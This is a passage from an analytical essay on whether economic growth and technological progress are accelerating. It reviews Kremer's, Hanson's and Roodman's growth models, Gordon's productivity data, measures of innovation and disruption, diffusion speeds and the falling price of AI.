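Someone who has no idea whether the growth rate is rising might put the chance at 50%. If a thoughtful observer then reports that change is faster than ever, how far the estimate should move depends on how often observers report this when the growth rate is rising, compared with when it is not.

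Say that observers report acceleration 95% of the time when it is happening, and 90% of the time when it is not, because recent events always loom large. By Bayes's rule, the chance that acceleration is real becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51%

The report has moved the estimate by about one percentage point. With other figures for how often people report acceleration in steady times, the answer changes a great deal:

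| Chance of a report when growth is steady | Chance that acceleration is real, given a report |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 90% | 51% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 10% | 90% |

Adding more observers helps only if they make mistakes independently. Ten independent reports of the 90% kind would raise the chance to 63%. If all ten share the same bias, so that they are right or wrong together, their reports provide no more evidence than one. Kurzweil's fifteen lists are much closer to the second case.

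An unfashionable report would be more informative. If observers nearly always see acceleration, one who denies it lowers the chance from 50% to 33%.

But people have not always reported acceleration. Of the eleven writers from 1306 to 1623 discussed earlier, only three made a claim about speed, and Goodman thought in 1616 that the whole world was wearing out. More recently, the physicist Jonathan Huebner and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann have argued that innovation has slowed. So the simplest version of the memory theory, in which every age must feel that history is speeding up, is false. Recency bias may be universal, but a person who believes in a lost golden age can remember recent events very well and see them as signs of decline.

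People don't always report acceleration, but their reports have often matched the facts badly. A year after Newton published his laws of motion, Perrault thought that progress had almost stopped, and Condorcet described a self-accelerating process when French incomes were hardly growing. Michelet and Siemens were more accurate. If observers report acceleration 30% of the time when it is real and 27% of the time when it is not, a report raises the probability that it is real from 50% to only 53%.

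The belief in acceleration has also been commonplace since the nineteenth century, which probably makes people readier to express it even when progress is slow. In 1970 the American writer Alvin Toffler published *Future Shock*, a bestseller about people overwhelmed by ever faster change. Within a few years, productivity growth had slowed sharply in most rich countries.

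## World economic growth: continuous acceleration or a few jumps

World output, the value of everything people produce in a year, probably took thousands of years to double in prehistory. It doubled between 2000 and 2019. Few economists doubt that its growth rate has risen enormously over the long run, but they disagree about how. Growth may have sped up continuously, with the economy growing faster as it got larger. Or the growth rate may have jumped once or twice, with long periods of roughly steady growth before and after each jump. Forecasters would have a trend to extend if growth sped up continuously, but hardly if it jumped only once or twice.

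### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960 without an economic theory behind it. The American economist Michael Kremer supplied one. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, reasons as follows, where N is the world's population and A is the level of technology:

1. Output depends on technology, people and land. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output is therefore ANᵃ, where a is below 1, perhaps about two-thirds.
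2. Population grows when people have more than they need to live on and shrinks when they have less, as Malthus thought. Better technology therefore produces more people, not richer ones. If a is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
3. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate. In symbols, the growth rate of A is gN, where g is a constant.
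4. Population grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is gN/(1 − a).

This is simple hyperbolic growth. Condorcet described a similar loop, but he expected the extra discoverers to come from schools, whereas in Kremer's model they come from births.

The theory applies to the whole world, not to individual countries. Belgium has far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Belgians can use ideas from everywhere.

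Kremer tested the theory on population estimates that start with 125,000 early humans in 1,000,000 BC. Most of his figures up to 1900 come from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Population grew by an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, by 0.073% from then until 1600, and by about 2% in the 1960s. Over the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

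Kremer also looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. If all four regions started with the same technology and population density, the larger ones should have had more inventors and pulled ahead. The table compares population densities in 1500 with the model's predictions. Kremer chose the model's constant to match the Old World.

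| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² in 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.03 |

The regions' levels of technology in 1500 also followed their order of size, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the regions differed in other ways, such as how many local plants and animals people could domesticate. The prediction for the Americas is also about six times too low, and to match the Old World, Kremer needed a constant about six times higher than the one from his world series. The comparison is decent evidence that larger populations invent more, but it can't show that growth rises in exact proportion to population.

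### Hanson's three modes

The economist Robin Hanson reached a different conclusion from much the same numbers. DeLong (1998) had turned Kremer's population series into estimates of world output, using a link between income and population growth that held from about 1850 to 1950. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) replaced the oldest figures with newer ones, partly from genetics, and fitted a few exponentials to the series.

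In this kind of model, each way of life, or mode, grows at its own constant rate. A faster mode starts out too small to affect the total but eventually overtakes the older one, and the growth rate of the whole economy rises to a new level. Hanson suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. His preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part |
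|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | From the start of the series, 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy grew about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson also included an earlier speed-up of about 150 times, from animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to the hunting economy. If the next speed-up is of similar size, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this change would probably come within a century.

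Two transitions in human history, or three if the earlier growth in brain size is counted, are very little evidence for a forecast, and Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time changed with the details of his model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message announcing the work, Hanson (1998) estimated between one month and four years. The final version, Hanson (2000), shortened this to days, though he wrote there that the record only weakly suggests it.

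His curve fits the data much more closely than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%. But it has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has at most three. A better test is to fit a model to old data and compare its predictions with what happened later. Using data only up to 1900, a version with four modes predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

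The preferred version has matched growth poorly since. If industry overtook the older part of the economy in 2020, world output should have been growing at about half of industry's rate, or roughly 5.5% a year. It grew at about 3% before the pandemic and has returned to about that rate.

A history of jumps could also end in a singularity. If each growth mode lasts for nine doublings of the economy and the next mode is 150 times faster, a mode in which the economy doubles every two weeks would last about four months. The economy would then double about every two hours, and that mode and infinitely many later ones would all fit into a single day. Hanson expected physical limits to prevent this.

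### Roodman's random histories

In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to continuous acceleration with better statistics. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He started with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ended with $73.6 trillion. His equation is roughly

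growth rate of Y = sYᴮ + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s is a constant and δ allows for decay, such as lost skills. Apart from the decay and the shocks, this is the equation dA/dt = kAʳ with r equal to 1 + B, so growth is exponential if B is zero and accelerates if B is higher.

The effects of economic shocks accumulate. A plague shrinks the economy, which then grows more slowly, so two histories that start out alike can end up thousands of years apart in economic development. Earlier researchers had fitted curves to economic growth without allowing for this.

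Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In half of his simulations from 2019 onward, output reaches infinity by 2047. The 95% range for that date is 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

That last figure is meaningful only if the equation is right, and Roodman's own checks show that it misses a lot:

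- When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the earlier data.
- Since 1990, output has been lower than the equation predicts from earlier history.
- When he applied the same method to output per head, the typical simulation exploded before 6600 BC.

The predicted date also keeps getting later. Using data only up to 2000, he got a median of 2031, or 2022 with DeLong's figures. For output to reach infinity in 2047, it would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Output has grown by about a fifth since 2019, which puts the date at around 2050 if the constants stay the same.

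Errors in the ancient figures have a fairly small effect on the projected date. When Roodman multiplied or divided the oldest figures by almost three, and changed later ones by less, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050.

He does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources to a related model, its economy grew explosively, used up the resources and collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either boom or crash.

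Roodman also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, he gives the example of an economy with one unit of technology and one unit of everything else, including workers and machines, whose output is the two multiplied together. It invests enough to double both, so output rises fourfold, from 1 to 2 × 2 = 4. It can now invest four times as much, so it adds four units to each instead of one, and output rises ninefold, to 6 × 6 = 36.

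Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever people spend on it. In Roodman's example, growth leads to more growth through investment of every kind, rather than through births as in Kremer's model. If Roodman is right, falling birth rates would not necessarily end the acceleration.

### Guesses about the ancient world

All three models need figures for periods when few people kept such records. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined the sources of these figures in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He reports that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

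Population estimates for the period after AD 1 are not much better. The atlas gives 170 million people for AD 1, but the demographer John Durand's range, which Kremer lists in an appendix, has a midpoint of 300 million. Whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down depends on which figure is used.

| Source for AD 1 and 1500 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
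|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones (170 and 425 million) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| Durand (300 and 510 million) | 0.043% | 0.035% |

(Both rows start from the atlas's 4 million people in 10,000 BC.)

Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a single transition fits at least as well. When he fitted a curve to the population figures up to 1700, the exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range consistent with exponential growth. He also doubts that ideas drove most growth before modern times, since farmers could feed more people by clearing more land or spreading existing crops.

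Kremer's own tests for a break are ambiguous. He found no sign of one at 1800 in the full series, but he could find one when he left out the years after 1960.

More recent work mostly supports a transition. In Yakovenko's 2025 analysis, world population follows a much steeper curve after about 1700 than before. The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870, allowing for the way plagues raised wages. They found no growth before about 1600, modest growth until about 1800, and faster growth after that. This looks like a change spread over two centuries or more, but the estimates cover only England, and a world trend could have been rising elsewhere.

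### Simplicity and the exponent

In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, the American AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the population of AD 1 is too uncertain to show whether growth sped up between then and 1500. But he thought that people who throw out weak evidence should return to what they believed before seeing it, and that they should have favored continuous acceleration to begin with.

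His main reason was the number of free parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the model. A model with three exponentials needs a starting level and a growth rate for each. If somebody chooses all of these after seeing the data, a close fit is unsurprising. It may be quite likely that growth came in three modes, but any particular set of three modes is much less likely, and a fair comparison has to account for that.

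Christiano also pointed out that a sudden switch from one exponential to another does not explain why growth rates rose over several centuries after 1500, the period with the best data. He suspected that people believe in separate revolutions largely because of traditional stories about history, which are no more reliable than the figures Garfinkel rejects.

Garfinkel answered that a transition can take several hundred years and need not look like two exponentials joined together. Modern economies differ from earlier ones in their energy sources, education, finance and organised research, among other things. He also noted that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, a one-off event, helped the population of the Old World to grow after 1500. Christiano replied that such a long list is a poor argument for a jump unless all the items changed at about the same time.

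Preferring the simpler model is reasonable when the data are this poor, but it doesn't do much to decide between these models. Roodman's equation is simple, but it fits both the nineteenth century and the period since 1960 poorly. A model with a single transition needs fewer adjustable numbers than Hanson's series of modes, so Christiano's objection applies less strongly to it.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly argued against a B of 1, the value that follows from Kremer's finding that growth rises in proportion to population. But in Roodman's equation, output reaches infinity at a finite date for any B above zero, so evidence that B is not 1 is not evidence against a singularity.

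He is right about the mathematics, but the size of B still matters. If the trend holds, the time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. At today's 3% a year, that is 33 years if B is 1, 61 years if it is 0.55 and 333 years if it is 0.1. Over three centuries, something the equation leaves out would almost certainly disrupt the trend.

### Falling birth rates and the slowdown

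In its simplest form, Kremer's loop leads to an infinite population. Kremer did not expect this, because his fuller model ends the acceleration:

1. As technology improves faster and faster, population eventually can't grow quickly enough to absorb all the gains, so people get richer.
2. Above a certain income, richer people have fewer children. Time becomes more valuable as wages rise, especially for women, and parents invest more in educating each child.
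3. Population growth slows, so the number of potential inventors stops growing at an increasing rate.

The American blogger Scott Alexander has argued that falling birth rates prevented an economic singularity that had been due early in this century. Until about 1960, the doubling time of world output had been shrinking towards zero. After that, growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to extra people.

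Maddison's estimates make it possible to check how much of the slowdown came from population. The table gives average yearly growth.

| Period | Population | Output per head | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 1973–2001 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 3.1% |

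Growth in total output fell by 1.8 percentage points after 1973, and slower population growth directly accounts for only 0.3 points of that fall. Fewer births would also mean fewer inventors, but a drop in births in 1965 would not have reduced the number of new researchers until about 1990. Part of the slowdown was probably a return to normal, since Europe and Japan had been rebuilding and catching up with the United States after the war.

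Alexander acknowledged that most new technology comes from a few rich countries, where population growth slowed earlier. This makes the timing fit his argument better but creates another difficulty. According to Roodman, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per head kept growing at about 1.7% a year. A rising share of people working in research may have made up for slower population growth, but as Price had seen, that share can't keep rising forever.

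So falling birth rates are a good explanation of why population stopped growing hyperbolically and why it would have been hard for output growth to keep accelerating, but a weaker one of why output growth slowed when it did.

### What each reading implies

If the feedback loop depends on people, growth should now slow down. In a version of the model that Kremer considered plausible, technology improves in the long run by two percentage points a year for every percentage point of population growth. Technological progress would then gradually fade once world population peaked, unless something else, such as AI, did the work of the missing researchers.

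If the feedback loop works through investment in general, as in Roodman's example, the slowdown since 1960 could be a pause, because richer societies can put more money into research even when they have fewer children. But more than sixty years without a higher growth rate is a long time for an economy that has doubled several times in that period.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that a history of separate jumps would allow for another one. But we could not tell from that history when it would come. Even a rough probability depends on how one measures time. Suppose there has been one jump since 10,000 BC. That is one jump in 12,000 years, so counting by years, the chance of another in the next century is less than 1%. But output has doubled only about 15 times since 10,000 BC. At 3% growth a year, it will double about four more times in the next century, and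 if jumps come at a steady rate per doubling, the chance is about a quarter. Christiano prefers to count doublings because change takes less time in a faster-growing economy. That seems sensible, but it partly assumes the answer, because the unit of time already reflects the past speed-up.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* suggests a more modest argument. Growth has accelerated greatly in the past, and no explanation for this is widely trusted, so we should assign some probability to it happening again. This argument is hard to reject, but the same lack of understanding means we can't rule out a long decline either.

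Better figures for the centuries before 1500 would help most in distinguishing continuous acceleration from a single transition. Archaeologists can estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains in a region. In several regions these estimates show a burst of growth at about the time intensive farming began, which looks more like a jump than continuous acceleration. But people also leave different kinds of remains when they change how they live, so an apparent rise in population may only reflect a new way of life.

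Christiano thought China's population was the only series good enough to count as evidence by itself. In Kremer's figures, the population grew by about 0.04% a year from 200 BC to 1000 and by 0.15% a year from 1000 to 1600, which looks like continuous acceleration well before China industrialised. But if the second period ends in 1400, after the Mongol conquest and a series of epidemics, the rate is only 0.05%. Swings of that size could hide a trend or create the appearance of one.

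Future data could be more informative. Kremer's theory predicts that growth in output per head will weaken within a few decades after the number of researchers levels off. If growth stays steady anyway, people matter less to the loop than he thought. The early sign of a new mode of the kind Hanson describes would be a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest and doesn't slow down as it becomes large. Fast-growing industries are common, but nearly all have slowed long before they made up most of the economy.

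## Whether invention and its spread have sped up since 1870

World economic growth has not accelerated since the 1960s, and technological progress may have slowed. Nordmann, a German philosopher born in 1956, argued in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann granted that computing and the birth-control pill had mattered greatly in his own lifetime, but he thought that little had come of the moon landings and that biotechnology had not yet affected his life at all.

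Nordmann's comparison was not quite fair, because it set about eighty years of his grandmother's life against only about fifty of his own. Some readers objected to his choice of inventions. One listed about a hundred changes since 1957, including heart pacemakers and container shipping, and another complained that the article's timeline showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. Nordmann was also wrong to say that deaths from stroke continued practically unabated. The age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had fallen by about 70% since 1970.

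Nordmann's criticism of extrapolation was stronger. People using brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending the bits took great concentration, which the trend line did not measure. In 2023 two research teams enabled paralysed people to communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation, so the forecast was premature but not absurd.

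### American productivity since 1890

The American economist Robert Gordon has made the best-known statistical case for a slowdown. He calls the hundred years after 1870 a revolution unique in human history, made possible by a cluster of great inventions, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. Gordon (2016) reports in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that American life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72 in that century, or 2.7 years per decade. From 1980 to 2015 it rose by about 1.5 years per decade. Some slowing was inevitable, because a country that has already prevented most infant deaths cannot repeat that gain.

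His main evidence is output per hour of work. The table combines that paper's figures with those in Gordon (2018), *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50% | 47 years |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% | 25 years |
| 1970–2006 | 1.75% | 40 years |
| 2006–2016 | 0.97% | 72 years |

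The rate of growth rose in about 1920 and later fell back. Better education and more equipment per worker contributed about the same amount in 1920–1970 as before and after. The remaining growth is total factor productivity, the usual proxy for the effect of new technology. *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016) gives Gordon's figures for its annual growth: 1.89% from 1920 to 1970, 0.57% from 1970 to 1994, 1.03% from 1994 to 2004 and 0.4% from 2004 to 2014. The revival from 1994 to 2004 came when businesses replaced paper and filing cabinets with networked computers.

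These figures miss much of what matters to people, such as running water and lower infant mortality. Gordon thinks they missed more before 1970 than after, so better measurement would make the slowdown look larger. The British economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that including the value of longer life tripled measured growth in income per person in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950.

Gordon also forecast growth of 1.20% a year for 2015 to 2040, which people can now begin to check. He averaged growth over 1970–1994 and 2004–2015, which gave 1.38% a year, and subtracted 0.18 points because educational progress was slowing. He excluded 1994–2004 because he thought its burst of growth was unlikely to recur, but leaving out the one recent boom meant assuming much of the slow growth he forecast.

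So far growth has probably beaten the forecast. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.2% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5% in 2007–2019. Gordon's figures cover the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity grows more slowly. Business outside farming makes up about 76% of the economy, so if productivity in the rest did not grow at all, productivity overall would have grown by about 1.7% a year. That is above the forecast of 1.20% but far below 2.82%.

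Labor productivity growth has returned to its average but has not yet risen above it. That average is 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Total factor productivity has grown more slowly, by 0.9% a year from 2019 to 2024, the same rate as in the 1990s, according to the Bureau's *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs*. Its growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, according to the yearly series in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The same series shows a rise of 3.9% in 2021 and a fall of 1.1% in 2022, so a single year's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

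### Counting innovations per head

Productivity measures the effects of invention. In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, tried to count inventions directly. He took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873 and by 2005 had fallen to about seven a year per billion people, roughly the rate of 1600. He projected that it would return to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

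The result depends heavily on dividing by population. A rate of seven innovations a year per billion people meant about four a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, because the population had grown more than elevenfold. The yearly total is a better measure of how fast life is changing, since everyone can use an invention whoever made it. The rate per head is a better guide to how hard invention is, but the whole world's population is a poor denominator even for that, because most people in 1873 had no chance to become inventors, and nor did many of the people added since.

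The list has problems too, because a history book has limited space and an editor in 2004 could not know which inventions of the 1990s would turn out to matter. Kurzweil fairly called the selection arbitrary, but the same criticism applies to his own milestones. Recency bias should have inflated the count for the latest decades, so it does not explain the decline.

Huebner claimed that American patents per head had peaked in 1915. Later writers have sometimes left out "per head". Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, cites Huebner for a decline in the number of patents since 1850–1900, although that number has risen enormously. The rate per head has also passed its 1915 level. The patent office issued about 0.4 patents per thousand Americans in 1915, and by 2019 it issued about 0.5 per thousand to American inventors alone.

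### Breakthrough patents

Most patents matter little, and their number depends more on the practices of lawyers and patent offices than on progress. In 2021 the economists Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy published a method for identifying important patents by their wording. They compared the text of about nine million American patents issued since 1840. If a patent uses terms that few earlier patents used but many later ones do, it was probably new and influential. They divided each patent's similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones, and called the top tenth breakthroughs.

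The method works for the nineteenth century, when patents did not yet list the earlier patents they built on. It also gives high scores to inventions that historians consider important, such as the telephone.

Breakthroughs per person came in three waves. Electricity and transport led the first, around the 1870s and 1880s. Chemicals and electricity led the second, in the 1920s and early 1930s, and computing and communications led the third, which began in about 1985. Productivity tended to grow faster in the years after a wave.

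Huebner's peak in 1873 falls within a real wave, but neither a steady decline nor a steady acceleration followed it. The wave since 1985 may be partly due to American courts making software easier to patent in the 1980s and 1990s. Another study of American patents, which Solé and colleagues cite, found that wholly new technological capabilities are appearing more slowly, while inventors keep finding new combinations of existing ones.

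### More researchers for the same growth

A steady flow of progress can hide a growing effort. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in 2020 in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". They start from

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues' best example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of about 35% a year. That rate hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, but the number of researchers working on it rose 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year.

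"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. At that pace, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of r, the exponent in dA/dt = kAʳ, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. If the number of researchers is constant, r equals 1 minus the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% improvement in technology. In chips, research productivity fell by about 0.2% for every 1% improvement, so r is about 0.8. In the whole economy, it fell by about 3% for every 1% gain in total factor productivity, so r is about −2. Both estimates are below 1, and sustained growth has needed ever more researchers.

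The estimate for the whole economy is the less secure one, because research productivity there falls whenever growth slows, whatever the reason. In a 2025 paper, "Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas", Teresa Fort and colleagues studied American firms over 46 years. They found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between a firm's patents and its growth was fairly stable, but that the part of growth unrelated to patents had weakened. If that is right, much of the slowdown has causes other than research. But a patent is a less consistent unit of measurement than a transistor, and the result doesn't affect the chip figures.

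Developers of frontier AI also spend more and more for each advance. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, found in November 2026 that training costs were rising 3.5-fold a year. Its index of what the best models can do has gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Progress on this index has sped up, but its points are not percentages, so dividing them by cost would not give a measure of research productivity comparable with the one for chips.

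### Whether papers and patents became less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become less disruptive. They studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with an index based on citations:

1. Take a paper and find everything that cited it, or cited one of its references, in the next five years.
2. A later work that cites the paper but none of its references counts as +1. The paper seems to have made its predecessors unnecessary.
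3. A later work that cites both counts as −1, because the paper seems to have added to its predecessors.
4. A later work that cites only the references counts as 0. The index is the average.

Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Depending on the field, the average score fell by between 92% and 100% for papers from 1945 to 2010, and by between 79% and 92% for patents from 1980 to 2010.

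These are averages, and the number of highly disruptive works published each year was about the same in 2010 as in 1945, while the number of ordinary papers was far larger. A steady number of disruptive works among far more papers fits Bloom and colleagues' finding, but it would not mean that fewer appeared each year.

A more serious dispute concerns missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot show later work citing them, so every citation of the paper counts as +1 and the paper gets a perfect score. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that such papers, which are more common in older records, had produced the decline. They also found that a bug in plotting software had left the perfect scores out of the original charts.

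A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that papers with proper records always average 0.05, and that references are missing for 40% of papers in 1945 and 5% in 2010. The overall average would then fall by more than three-quarters, from 0.43 to about 0.10, without any change in science.

Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline remains significant when they exclude papers without references, and that their critics' own statistical model also shows it. They added that the critics' database has nearly three times as many such papers as their own. Separately, Jeffrey Macher and colleagues found that the patent data omitted references to patents from before 1976, which made early patents look more disruptive, and that the decline shrinks greatly when those references are included. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists have grown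 longer, which by itself lowers the index.

Some of the decline may well be real. But the original figures of 90% or more are not a reliable measure of how much science has slowed, because nobody has yet separated the change in research from the change in how people record it.

### How long inventions take to spread

The spread of technology looks quite different. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published estimates of how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Few countries recorded when a technology was first used, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from later statistics. If two countries' curves of use have the same shape but one runs twenty years behind, the country with the later curve probably started twenty years later.

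On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships and less than twenty years for personal computers and the internet.

The data exaggerate this trend somewhat. They end in 2003, so the longest lag they could record was little more than thirty years for a computer invented in the 1970s, compared with about two hundred for a steamship. The computer's average lag also leaves out countries that had not yet adopted it. But few such countries remained by 2003, and the difference between a century and two decades is too large for these limits in the data to explain fully.

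A country can have its first tractors long before most of its farmers have one, so the date of adoption is only part of diffusion. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how early they adopted technologies, but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used them.

### Years to 50 million users

A popular chart makes the speed-up look much greater. It gives the time each invention took to reach 50 million users: 75 years for the telephone, 38 for radio, 13 for television, four for the internet and 19 days for the game Pokémon Go.

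One problem is that 50 million is a different share of the population each time. When Bell patented the telephone in 1876, the United States had about 46 million people, so the telephone could not have had 50 million users there at the time.

The chart also starts technologies at different stages, counting radio from the first experiments of the 1890s but the internet from the early 1990s, more than twenty years after its first links in 1969. Regular radio broadcasting began in the United States in 1920, and the 1930 census found radios in 12 million homes, where about 50 million people lived. If radio is counted from 1920 and the internet from 1969, radio took ten years to reach 50 million people, rather than 38, and the internet took almost thirty.

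The items also differ greatly in what it took to adopt them. Telephone companies had to string wires to every house. People joined Pokémon Go on phones they already owned, using existing networks, and many stopped playing within weeks. The spread of the smartphone would be a fairer comparison with the spread of the telephone.

### Generative AI, the computer and the internet

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming avoided some of these problems by surveying Americans about generative AI in the way that earlier government surveys had asked about computers and the internet. In August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, about 55% of adults under 65 used generative AI. About 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic, and about 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its model in 1981.

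This is good evidence that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers. The choice of starting dates is still somewhat arbitrary, since hobbyists could buy small computers before 1981 and programmers could use OpenAI's GPT-3 before ChatGPT. Cost explains much of the gap. IBM's cheapest PC cost $1,565, more than $5,000 in today's money, whereas anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free.

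The difference was much smaller at work. In their first survey, in 2024, Bick and colleagues found that generative AI was spreading through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer had. In 2025 people used it for less than 6% of all working hours and estimated that it saved them about 1.6% of their time. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) still describes adoption by businesses as limited but rising, especially in the technology sector.

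### The falling price of AI

Prices may be the strongest evidence that AI differs from earlier technologies. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises David Roodman's comparison of the cost of AI with other famous price falls. Roodman, who had earlier modelled the growth of world output, looked for the cheapest AI model at each date that could reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

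The table uses the yearly rates in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. A 2-fold fall means the price halves in a year.

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in price | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity, US | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 14 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 20 months |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 5 years |
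| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 14 months |
| AI of a given ability | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 3 months |

Roodman and Bye describe AI's price as falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, which refers to the halving times.

The comparison is between three years of AI and decades of other technologies, and technologies often improve unusually fast for a few years. Between late 2007 and late 2011, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million to under $8,000, or roughly 5.5-fold a year. Those were sequencing's best four years, and their rate was much closer to AI's. The price of AI at a given level of ability also falls more slowly over time, by 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

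Estimates of the fall in price vary widely with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year, on one mathematics test, to a thousandfold a year. Developers may also train models to do well on the tests, and few customers switch to the cheapest model every month. Nils Lehr, a reader of the 2026 comparison, pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may be a subsidy. But a subsidy could hardly account for a 725-fold drop, and AI would still rank first in the table if its price actually took twice as long to halve.

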